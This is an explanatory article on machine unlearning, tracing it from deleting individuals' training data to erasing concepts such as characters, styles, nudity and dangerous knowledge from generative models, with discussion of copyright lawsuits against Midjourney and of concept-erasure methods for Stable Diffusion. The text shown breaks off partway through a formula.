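# Unlearning Concepts in Generative AI for Safety and Copyright

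## What is machine unlearning, and how did its target move from training examples to concepts?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that something it learned no longer affects it. When the field began in the 2010s, engineers wanted to remove the effect of a person's data from their models if that person withdrew it, without paying to retrain the models. Since 2023 researchers have also used the term for making image generators and language models forget whole concepts. A concept here is a subject, character, style, person or field of knowledge that a model has learned across many training examples, such as Spider-Man, a painter's manner, nudity or the chemistry of toxic molecules. Copyright owners and safety authorities want models to forget some concepts, but success is much harder to define than it was for the original problem, partly because of the way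 models store what they learn.

### Weights are not records

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called model weights or parameters. Training is the search for good ones. The algorithm starts from random weights. It runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It then repeats this with the next batch. For a classifier, the right answer is a label such as "cat". For a language model, it is the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. For a diffusion model, a common kind of image generator, it is the clean picture behind a noisy one. Once training ends, the developer needs only the weights to run the model.

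A given photograph or paragraph therefore has no location of its own in the finished model. Its effect consists of many small shifts in the weights, which add to the shifts from every other example. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why these shifts can't simply be reversed. There is no efficient way to measure how far a single example moved the weights of a deep network. Training also shuffles its batches at random, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. And each update starts from the weights that earlier updates produced, so an example used early in training influences every later step.

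A database administrator can fulfill a deletion request by deleting one row and leaving the others unchanged, but there is no way to cleanly identify and delete one contained piece of information from a model's parameters, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A developer can instead delete the record from the training data and train a new model on what remains. Deleting the record without retraining may keep a user's data out of future models, but Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) point out in *Descent-to-Delete* that the data still influences existing models, from which attackers can sometimes extract facts about particular training examples.

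### Forgetting a person's data

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning" and described systems that could remove a piece of data along with everything they had computed from it. One motive was privacy, and another was security, since an attacker who adds false examples to a malware detector's training data can stop it from detecting malware until the operator removes them. The third was to spare users unwanted recommendations. A member of Cao and Yang's laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and he kept getting news about the show on his phone even after deleting the search.

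Cao and Yang's 2015 method works for algorithms that depend on the data only through sums. Suppose a simple spam filter has learned from 400 spam messages, 120 of which contain the word "prize". It estimates the probability of "prize" in spam as 120/400, or 0.300. To unlearn one of those 120 messages, the operator subtracts one from each count and gets 119/399, about 0.298, the same result as retraining without the message. Cao and Yang used this method to make a malicious JavaScript detector forget a sample in under a second, while retraining took more than a day. Neural networks can't be reduced to a few fixed sums because each training step depends on the results of earlier steps. Bourtoule and colleagues note that for these networks, the method's result can drift without bound from the retrained one unless the number of steps is small.

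Much of the later demand for unlearning came from data protection law. The European Union passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it took effect in 2018. Article 17, the "right to erasure" or "right to be forgotten", lets people demand, with exceptions, that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers have often read the article as covering both the data and models trained on it. Bogen and colleagues stress that this reading is still open to debate. If it holds, a company that received one person's request would have to either scrap a model built from the data of thousands of other people or retrain it, perhaps repeatedly as requests came in.

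Researchers faced the same problem outside commerce. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin with an email in which the UK Biobank told one of them that some participants had withdrawn and asked that researchers stop using their data. The Biobank held genetic and medical records from half a million participants, and scientists had already trained thousands of classifiers on those records.

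### The retraining standard

In the original machine unlearning problem, the training set D is divided into a forget set F, whose influence on the model must be removed, and a retain set R, which is the rest of D. The goal is a model like the one that training from scratch on R would have produced. This is the retraining standard. Retraining on R meets it trivially and is often called the "gold standard" in the technical literature.

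"Like" needs care, because training is random. Two honest retrainings on R give two different sets of weights, so there is no single correct model to match. Cao and Yang dealt with this by accepting an unlearned system that agreed with any one of the possible retrained systems, and they measured agreement as the share of test inputs on which the two gave the same prediction. Ginart and colleagues replaced the single model with a probability distribution. In their definition, exact unlearning holds when, for every D and every example to be deleted,

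Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(R).

Here F is the single example, though the definition extends to larger forget sets. An observer given a model from either side could only guess which procedure produced it.

Approximate unlearning allows a small gap. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the general form: choose a measure of distance between distributions and a tolerance, and require the distance between the unlearned and the retrained models to stay within it. The best-known version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible models,

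Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1, for instance, an outcome that has a 20% chance under retraining can have at most a 22.1% chance, plus δ, under unlearning. Setting both numbers to zero brings back the exact definition.

Proofs that a method meets such a bound exist mostly for simple models. Neel and colleagues proved theirs for convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Their method trains for a few more steps on the remaining data, then adds enough random noise to the weights to hide the small difference from a retrained model. They also distinguished two requirements that earlier work had conflated. The stricter one requires everything the provider stores to be indistinguishable from the result of retraining, while the weaker one covers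 only the published model. The weaker requirement allows faster algorithms, but users must trust the provider to guard a secret internal state that still carries traces of the deleted data.

The standard concerns only the influence of the deleted data. Ginart and colleagues observe that an algorithm that prints its entire dataset could still support perfect deletion, since it could print the dataset again without the deleted entry. The definition also allows harmful outputs, provided a model retrained without the deleted data would be equally likely to produce them.

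### Retraining only a part: SISA

A third option, between full retraining and approximation, is to organise training in advance so that each example can affect only a small part of the model. The best-known scheme is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule and colleagues designed with deep networks in mind.

Suppose a developer randomly divides 120,000 training images into 10 shards of 12,000 and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between the models. A vote of all ten models classifies each new image. If someone asks for one image to be deleted, the developer finds its shard and retrains only that model on the remaining 11,999 images. The other nine models can stay as they are because they were not trained on the image, so the deletion takes a tenth of the work of full retraining.

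Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The developer divides each shard into, say, four slices of 3,000 images and trains in stages, starting with the first slice and adding one more at each stage. Before adding a slice, the developer saves a copy of the weights. The stages process 3,000, 6,000, 9,000 and 12,000 images, or 30,000 in all, and the developer shortens each stage so that the total work matches ordinary training on the shard. If the unwanted image is in the last slice, only the last stage needs repeating, which is 12,000 of the 30,000, but if it is in the first slice, all four stages do. The average over the four positions is 22,500, or three quarters of the shard's training. Together, sharding and slicing reduce the computation needed for one deletion to 7.5% of full retraining on average, and to 4% in the best case.

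The saving shrinks quickly as deletion requests accumulate, because they affect different shards. Bourtoule and colleagues derive a formula for requests handled in one batch. Ignoring slicing, it implies that 10 random deletions in this example would require retraining on about 78,000 images, or 65% of the set. Thirty deletions would require retraining on about 115,000, leaving almost no saving.

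In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast. Accuracy (counting an answer as right if the true label was among the model's top five) fell by 19.45 points because each model had too few examples per category to learn from. In a further test, starting from a network already trained on other images closed most of that accuracy gap.

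*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that schemes of this kind guarantee exact unlearning only when requests are non-adaptive, meaning that people do not choose what to delete in response to the models the provider has released. Stronger guarantees require further changes to the scheme.

SISA saves less retraining as the target grows. A cartoon character that appeared in 1,000 of the 120,000 images would almost certainly turn up in every shard, and all ten models would need retraining. A developer who foresees the request can group the relevant images in advance. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest this for users who are likely to withdraw, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies a related idea to removing an entire class from an image classifier, using structured subsets to confine the retraining to particular components.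 But most of what people now want generative models to forget doesn't come with a list of the relevant training examples, as a class in a labelled dataset does.

### The turn of 2023

Image generators and chatbots reached a mass public in 2022, and the target of unlearning changed the following year. Researchers began to erase artists' styles and nudity from text-to-image models, and Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. Bogen and colleagues searched the main preprint server for papers on unlearning or model forgetting and counted 810 up to early December 2024. Of these, 428 had appeared that year, more than in all earlier years combined. Only 106 of the 810 mentioned the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. The search did not cover the full texts, so this count is a lower bound on the law's influence, but privacy was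 no longer the only reason to work on unlearning.

The old definition does not fit the new targets, because applying the retraining standard to Spider-Man requires someone to first decide which training examples belong in F. Comic pages and film stills clearly do, but Bogen and colleagues ask about photographs of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes. If those photographs stay in the training data, a retrained model may still learn to draw the character. But if F includes everything that could contribute, such as all comic books, spiders, red and blue things and human figures, the model loses far more than Spider-Man. Because the standard takes F as given, two engineers could choose different sets, retrain from scratch, meet the standard perfectly, and end up with models that behave quite differently when a user asks for the character.

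One reason is that models generalise. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which is in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from patterns in that data. If one training text says that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another says that her house is in Philadelphia, a model may state that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. No training example contains that statement, so developers cannot delete it directly. Bogen and colleagues use the term higher-order concepts for large combinations of both kinds of information, such as Spider-Man, Cubism, toxicity and the ability to reason mathematically. They concede that the border between latent information and a concept is somewhat arbitrary. Because a concept is a pattern across examples, a model may still learn it from the remaining examples after some are deleted.

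Yoon and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is deciding how the model should behave after unlearning. Whoever makes the request has to make that policy decision, and a complete index of the training data would not settle it. They consider it a secondary problem that the forget set is hard to specify. A request to "forget Stephen King", for example, might refer to the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of a defined dataset, though much of the field uses it more broadly.

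One response was to redefine the forget set. *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, a survey by Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), defines it as a set of unwanted outputs, whatever prompt produces them, rather than a set of training examples. For example, the operator of a language model trained on bank records might want it never to state a certain customer's income, whether the user asks about that customer by name or about "someone you know". Unlearning succeeds if the model does not give the unwanted outputs found in the training data, does not give similar ones absent from it, and answers everything else as before. Although the notation resembles the earlier version, this forget set can contain items that were never in D, and for those items retraining without F removes nothing from the training data.

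### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues describe how the term "unlearning" came to cover two goals. Removal takes the influence of training data out of the model weights. Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely, whatever the weights still hold. Retraining, SISA and the approximate methods with proofs are forms of removal. Suppression includes further training that steers a model away from certain content. It also includes output filters, which are separate checks that block a text or picture before the user sees it and don't change the model. Bogen and colleagues think such techniques have more in common with alignment, the general effort to make models behave as intended, than with unlearning.

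Suppression appealed to people working on generative models because it directly changes what a model produces, which is usually what people complain about. A generative model can produce an almost unlimited range of texts or pictures, whereas an image classifier that has unlearned some photographs still outputs labels such as "cat" or "dog", which hardly anyone objects to. Developers also do not have to trace a concept through the training data, because they can start with a set of prompts and unwanted answers. Finally, suppression works on models that already exist. SISA has to be in place before training begins, so developers cannot add it to a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3, and retraining a model of that size is often too expensive to consider.

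Achieving one goal does not achieve the other. A model retrained without a certain phone number meets the removal standard, but it has still learned what phone numbers look like and may produce that one. A filter that reliably blocks the number leaves its influence in the weights. Which failure matters depends on the complaint. Someone who never consented to the use of her data may not care what the model outputs, so a filter does not address her complaint, while a film studio may care mainly about the outputs.

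The law behind the early research was less uniform than the retraining standard suggests, since it sometimes required suppressing information rather than deleting it. Google had taken down 171,183 links by October 2014 under the European court ruling on the right to be forgotten, as Cao and Yang report. Taking down a link removes a page from search results but does not delete the page. In a 2019 case, according to Bogen and colleagues, the same court again had Google suppress results in the relevant countries without necessarily deleting the underlying information. Recent legal writing covers both goals, and *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) defines machine unlearning as "selectively removing or suppressing specific data". Under this definition, a company can report having "unlearned" something without saying whether it removed the data or suppressed it.

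### Concept unlearning as a requirement of its own

In September 2025, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues proposed "concept unlearning" as a new requirement for language models, separate from the old definition of unlearning, in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*. They argue that unlearning usually has two steps, finding the target examples and then removing their effect, and that research had concentrated on the second. For a person or an event, the first step fails because the relevant knowledge is spread over many documents in ways that nobody can trace, and the original training data is often no longer available.

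Yamashita and colleagues instead start from the model's knowledge. They define a concept as a named entity together with the facts that link it to other things, each written as a triplet of subject, relation and object: (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort), (Harry Potter, studied at, Hogwarts). The model has unlearned the concept if, for every possible prompt, its answer never completes one of these triplets, unless the prompt already contained that triplet. Nobody can check every prompt, so they test two kinds of question. One leaves out the entity: asked who defeated Voldemort, the model must not answer "Harry Potter". The other leaves out the attribute: asked where Harry Potter studied, it must not answer "Hogwarts". To find the facts to train against, they prompt the model itself for triplets about the concept, and they repeat this in every round of training so that a fact that survives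 one round can be trained against in the next. The facts behind the test questions come from outside the model; for real people, they come from the public database Wikidata.

This definition makes an abstract request testable by giving up the comparison with a retrained model. Its condition concerns only what the model writes, not the training data or the weights, so in the terms of Bogen and colleagues it is a standard for suppression. It also works far better for concepts that break down easily into facts about a named entity, such as a fictional wizard, than for those that don't, such as a painter's brushwork. Yamashita and colleagues restrict their definition to knowledge in triplet form and leave procedural knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, to future work.

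## What do copyright owners and safety authorities want models to forget?

Film studios make demands of AI developers about specific characters, writers about specific works, and governments about kinds of harm. They mostly ask developers to stop certain copying or certain outputs. The term "unlearning" comes mainly from researchers and policy advisers, who have proposed it as a response to these quite different demands.

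### What copyright protects

Copyright gives the creator of an original work, such as a picture, song or novel, the exclusive right to copy it and to make new works derived from it. In the United States, where the best-known lawsuits are under way, it covers a work's expression (the particular words, lines or notes the creator chose) but not the ideas or facts the work conveys. Anyone may write a novel about a boy at a school for wizards, but they may not copy J. K. Rowling's chapters. Style is generally unprotected too, so a painter can object to copies of her pictures but usually not to new pictures in her style.

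Characters fall in between. An orphaned wizard is only an idea, but courts protect a character apart from any one story if it is distinct enough. The federal appeals court that covers California set out a test in *DC Comics v. Towle*, a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile. A character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, it must be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and it must be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression, which rules out a magician in the standard costume. The court found that the Batmobile met all three requirements.

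The protection therefore covers pictures that nobody has drawn before. An image of Darth Vader on a surfboard can infringe even if it matches no frame of any film, so making a model forget particular frames does little for a studio that wants to protect its characters.

### Substantial similarity

A copyright owner who sues over an output must prove copying, since independent creation is a defence, and show that the output is "substantially similar" to the protected expression in the original. Bogen and colleagues describe the common tests for this as subjective, and no formula works across different kinds of art. Two works can resemble each other in a general way without infringement. Taking a colour scheme may be a problem for some works but not others.

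Engineers need a measure they can compute, either as a training target or a filter threshold. The law doesn't provide one, so whatever they choose is a substitute for the legal standard. Bogen and colleagues warn that a technique tuned to suppress images like one picture of Mickey Mouse may not catch images like a different picture of him.

Even a very close copy can be lawful. The American doctrine of fair use permits some copying, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original, and parody and commentary often qualify. Someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it at home is also unlikely to face liability. Whether an image is lawful may therefore depend on who uses it and how, which can't be determined from its pixels or the model's weights. Making a model unable to draw Spider-Man also prevents it from drawing parodies of him.

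### The studios' case against Midjourney

The most prominent demand about characters comes from Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), which the studios filed in a California federal court on June 11. The defendant, Midjourney, sells subscriptions to an image generator and reportedly had nearly 21 million subscribers by September 2024. The studios call the service a "virtual vending machine" for unauthorised copies. They allege that a subscriber who types a simple request for Darth Vader or the Minions can download a high-quality picture.

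Before suing Midjourney, Disney and Universal sent it letters listing characters that included Spider-Man, Groot, Shrek and Buzz Lightyear. According to the complaint, Midjourney told Disney in December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter, but it never answered Universal. In April 2025 it released a new version of the generator.

The studios object to both the training and the outputs, but the technical measures they describe concern outputs. They argue that Midjourney could reject prompts that ask for their characters and screen images before showing them. It already blocks nudity and violence, and some competitors already have copyright safeguards. The studios also accuse Midjourney of failing to "purge its Image Service" of their works, which sounds like removal in the strict sense, but they do not ask the court to have the model destroyed or retrained. They ask for damages, a ban on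 copying and distributing their works, and a ban on offering the service "without appropriate copyright protection measures". A good enough filter might satisfy that last condition without changing the model's weights. The ban on copying could also cover the training of future versions.

The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, wrote that they only want Midjourney to stop copying their films and distributing their characters, and do not seek to shut down its business, according to Hiru News' *Midjourney demands studios reveal AI use in legal battle*.

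Midjourney answers that its training is fair use and that the model learns statistical relationships without storing copies, according to the law firm Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*. Other courts have taken up the separate question of whether a model's weights can themselves be a copy. Midjourney has also said that the studios could have sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which typically shields online platforms from liability for what users post. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* disagreed about whether that shield covers a company whose own model makes the pictures. A takedown notice deals with an image that has been posted, but the model can still produce another one.

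No court has yet decided whether Midjourney infringed. In November 2025 Judge John Kronstadt merged the case with a similar one from Warner Bros., according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt consolidates Disney and Warner Brothers' suit v. Midjourney* (2025). In July 2026 Midjourney asked him to reject the claim that it contributed to infringement by its subscribers. It cited a Supreme Court ruling from March that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

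PayAuthors also describes a September 29, 2026 order on the training data. Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, with captions and metadata. Someone at the company must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The order is meant to collect evidence, but it would also give the studios the material to draw up a forget set, which people who want a concept removed rarely have.

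In a parallel case, another California federal judge refused in May 2026 to dismiss the same studios' claims against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. The judge found it plausible that near-perfect likenesses of the studios' characters infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026).

### Lyrics, books and styles

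Owners of copyrighted text usually want models to forget particular wording. Music publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2023 alleged that its model Claude reproduced song lyrics almost word for word. They wanted safeguards on Claude's outputs and an end to training on their lyrics. *The New York Times*, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, went further and asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its articles.

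Some authors object to the copying of their books but not to a model's outputs. Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books, including by downloading pirated versions. The judge noted that they did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, so making Claude unable to quote their books would not have addressed their complaint.

Demands to erase artists' styles have the weakest legal basis. Three artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023, partly because users could get pictures in an artist's style by typing the artist's name. Artists can sue over copies of their works in the training data or outputs, but a new picture that shares only their style is normally lawful, whether a person or a machine made it. In July 2024, the US Copyright Office advised against adding protection for style to a proposed federal law on digital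 replicas. A developer who erases a living painter's style is therefore mostly meeting an ethical or commercial demand.

### Sexual images

Sexual images of children are illegal to make, share or possess in most countries, and nobody's permission can make them lawful. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than a thousand confirmed cases in LAION-5B, a public index of billions of images that developers had used to train generators such as Stable Diffusion. Bogen and colleagues single out such material as a case where removing the data may be necessary but isn't sufficient. A model that has learned what children look like from some pictures and what adult nudity looks like from others may be able to combine the two.

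Intimate images made or shared without consent pose a different difficulty, because a nude picture of an adult is generally lawful if the person agreed to it, but the picture doesn't show whether they did. The target is therefore nudity combined with a real person who has not consented. Erasing all nudity would also remove life drawing and medical illustration. Erasing individual people isn't a general solution, because anyone can become a victim and a user may supply the victim's photograph with the prompt.

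Blocking a known image can also mean keeping the image or some record of it. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook once asked people to upload their own intimate images to a separate tool so that the company could recognise and remove them from its platform.

### Dual-use knowledge

Governments also worry about models that help people build weapons or attack computer systems. A US executive order, since rescinded, described the weapons risk as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The European Union's AI Act and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling severe risks, contain similar language. These documents describe a danger, but engineers can't determine from them which data belongs in a forget set.

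A few pieces of dangerous knowledge are easy to name, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But most are latent in more general knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that formulas for toxic molecules follow from high-school chemistry, and few people would want a model to forget that. Computer security has the same problem, since defenders need to understand the flaws that attackers exploit.

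The danger also depends on the user. If someone already has a recipe for a toxic compound but doesn't understand one step, a model might supply all that is missing by explaining an ordinary reaction of the kind found in textbooks. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Bogen and colleagues quote, the risk counts as high if a model gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training in a relevant field. Because this standard depends on both the person and the model, inspecting the weights alone can't settle whether a developer has met it.

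### Who proposed unlearning

The best-known policy document to recommend unlearning for safety is the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The panel wrote that machine unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as those that could help malicious users make explosives or biological and chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks. Although this claim was cautious, Bogen and colleagues cite it as a notable example of expecting too much, partly because unlearning can't control what people do with a model's answers.

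The proposal to use unlearning for copyright has come largely from computer scientists. In *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026) call it the most viable way to handle copyright takedown requests, given the cost of retraining. They built a test for models that take in both pictures and text, using 20 invented characters and logos and 2,420 question-and-answer pairs. A model first learns the characters and logos, then has to unlearn some of them. For the copyright owner, the test checks whether the model still gives key facts about the target, whether it does so when the character appears in new forms such as a toy or a T-shirt print, and whether its answers stay close in meaning to the originals. For the company running the model, it checks that everything else still works.

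The test is usefully demanding, because a character does appear on T-shirts. But it also goes beyond copyright, so a model could fail it without infringing anything. For example, Kwon and colleagues require the model to forget a character's main ability, even when the question contains no picture. Copyright would not normally stop anyone from answering, though it can protect invented facts. In 1998 a federal appeals court in New York held that a book of hundreds of quiz questions about the comedy *Seinfeld* infringed copyright. Kwon and colleagues also write that copyright holders are exercising their "right to be forgotten", although under the GDPR that right belongs to individuals and covers personal data.

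### Comparing the demands

| Demand | Target | Lawful uses | What people object to | Tolerance for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous characters | One character in any pose or medium | Parody, comment, licensed use | Training and outputs | Some, since money can compensate |
| Lyrics, books, articles | Particular wording | Short quotation, criticism, facts and ideas | Training, outputs, sometimes the model itself | Some for outputs |
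| Artists' styles | A manner shared by many pictures | Nearly all imitation | Training without consent, competing outputs | No legal limit in general |
| Sexual images of children | Any such image, real or generated | Practically none | Training data and outputs | None |
| Intimate images without consent | Nudity combined with a real person | Nude images made with consent | Training data and outputs | Very little |
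| Dual-use knowledge | The ability to give dangerous help | Medicine, teaching, defence | What the model enables people to do | Very little for the worst weapons |

The failure rate people can tolerate depends partly on how many prompts a model receives. In a June 2026 ruling on evidence, the court in the Midjourney case referred to tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. If a filter missed one in a thousand of 20 million such prompts, 20,000 pictures would still get through. A court can award damages for those pictures, and the studios are asking for up to $150,000 per infringed work. The same number of sexual images of children would be a disaster, and even one complete set of instructions for making a pathogen might be too many.

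How hard a user has to try to get an infringing picture may also matter. The same ruling lets the studios withhold the prompts that they tried on Midjourney but left out of their complaint, because such preparation for a lawsuit is confidential. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, objects that this makes it harder to find out how easily the model produces infringing pictures, which many people consider relevant to fair use. Bogen and colleagues want judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, without expecting perfect results. That standard suits copyrighted characters better than information about nerve agents.

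The four questions also leave out who runs the model. Midjourney runs its software on its own servers, so it can check every prompt and picture. The developer of an open-weight model can't, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. That developer has to change the weights even to address a complaint purely about outputs.

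## How is a concept erased from an image generator?

A developer who can't rely on a filter has to change the image generator's weights, either by training it further or by calculating new values for some of them. Researchers usually call this concept erasure. Three papers from 2023 introduced the main approaches, all using early versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators. Much of the research from 2026 still uses version 1.4, from 2022, although newer generators work differently internally.

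### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, meaning its main network predicts noise. In training, the algorithm adds a random amount of noise to a captioned picture and has the network estimate that noise. The training error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this for a few dozen steps until a clean picture is left. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the picture, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels.

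The prompt is a second input. A text encoder first converts each word or piece of a word, called a token, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Write n(x, c) for the noise that the network predicts in a noisy picture x when the prompt is c, and n(x) for its prediction when the prompt is empty. The difference n(x, c) − n(x) is the prompt's contribution. Image generators usually exaggerate it, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

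guided prediction = n(x) + s × [n(x, c) − n(x)]

A typical value of s is 7.5. Suppose that at one point in the picture the network predicts 0.20 without a prompt and 0.50 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The prompt's contribution is the difference, 0.30, and the guided prediction is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.30 = 2.45.

Many erasure methods change only two matrices, W_k and W_v, in each of the network's cross-attention layers, because these matrices are a small part of the model but the whole prompt passes through them. Each layer multiplies every token's embedding c by the two matrices to get a key W_k c and a value W_v c. Each region of the picture has its own list of numbers, called a query. The layer scores each query against every key, converts that query's scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values into the region in those proportions. For example, a region where an ear is forming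 might take most of its mixture from the token "cat". The keys therefore determine where in the picture a token acts, and the values determine what it contributes.

### Steering away from the concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs the name of the concept but no pictures of it. The aim is a model that makes a picture x less likely the more strongly the old model links x with the concept c:

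P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

The number η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule says that P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x). Substituting this, taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the picture removes the constant P(c) and leaves

∇ log P_new(x) = ∇ log P_old(x) − η × [∇ log P_old(x | c) − ∇ log P_old(x)]

Each of these gradients points from x towards more probable pictures. Subtracting predicted noise also moves a picture that way, and for noisy pictures the prediction equals the gradient up to a negative factor. Replacing each gradient with the matching prediction gives the target for further training:

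n_new(x, c) ← n_old(x) − η × [n_old(x, c) − n_old(x)]

When prompted with the concept's name, the model learns to predict the unconditional prediction minus η times the concept's contribution. In the example, with η = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. Guidance then steers the image away from the concept. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.20, the guided prediction for "Van Gogh" is 0.20 + 7.5 × (−0.30) = −2.05, compared with 2.45 in the old model.

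Training uses two copies of the model, one that is updated and one that stays frozen. The first copy partly denoises a picture, using the concept's name as the prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that picture with and without the name, and the algorithm adjusts the first copy so that its own prediction moves towards a target computed from those two predictions. ESD repeats this 1,000 times, with one picture each time.

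The result depends on which weights change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, so it erases a concept mainly when the prompt names it, which suits an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other weights and erases the concept largely regardless of the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for nudity, which often appears in images even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD-u cut the number of pictures with exposed body parts from 796 to 134, across 4,703 prompts from the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark. In a test on ten kinds of object, with a separate edited model for each, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. Results varied widely between objects. The rate was 0.4% for French horns but 54.2% for churches, which were often still recognisable without their crosses. In a test of ESD-x, 13 people rated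 from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Imitations by the original model averaged 3.21 and those by the edited model 1.12. Other real works by the artist scored only 3.85, and works by a similar artist 3.16, so people found style hard to judge even when no AI was involved.

A higher η erases more of the concept but does more damage to unrelated images. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%. Image quality also depends on η. It is usually measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures using features from an image-recognition network. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. Compared with real photographs, the original model's images scored 14.50, while ESD-u's scored 13.68 at η = 1 and 17.27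 at η = 3.

### Mapping the concept to a substitute

ESD's training target specifies what to avoid but not what to draw instead. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) had the user choose a substitute, called an anchor. The anchor is normally broader than the concept being erased, such as a cat for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, a robot for R2D2, or a painting for a Van Gogh.

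To erase Grumpy Cat, they had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats and used Stable Diffusion to make 1,000 pictures from them. They then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt, added noise to the pictures, and trained the model to shrink the distance

‖n_new(x, "photo of a Grumpy Cat") − n_new(x, "photo of a cat")‖

The algorithm treats the second prediction as fixed and adjusts only the first to match it. Because the target's name, "Grumpy Cat", contains the anchor's name, "cat", the training error includes another term that keeps ordinary cat prompts working. A simpler variant trains the model on pictures of random cats captioned "Grumpy Cat", but it took longer and worked less well on some characters. Kumari and colleagues also tried the most obvious method, training the model to do badly on pictures of the target, but the model's pictures turned into noise as training went on.

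Ablation takes about five minutes per concept. Its clearest result is on memorised images, which are a narrower target than a style or character. Some prompts make Stable Diffusion reproduce a training picture almost exactly. To remove such an image, ablation uses rewordings of the prompt that rarely reproduce it as anchors. Over eight such prompts, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. For a prompt about a Captain Marvel poster, it fell from 95% to 0.5%. The limits were clearer for styles. After the removal of Van Gogh, the model could still paint *The Starry Night* if the prompt gave its title.

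ESD and ablation are closer than they look. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, write the usual objective for this kind of training as

‖n_new(x, c) − n_old(x, target)‖² + λ × ‖n_new(x, r) − n_old(x, r)‖²

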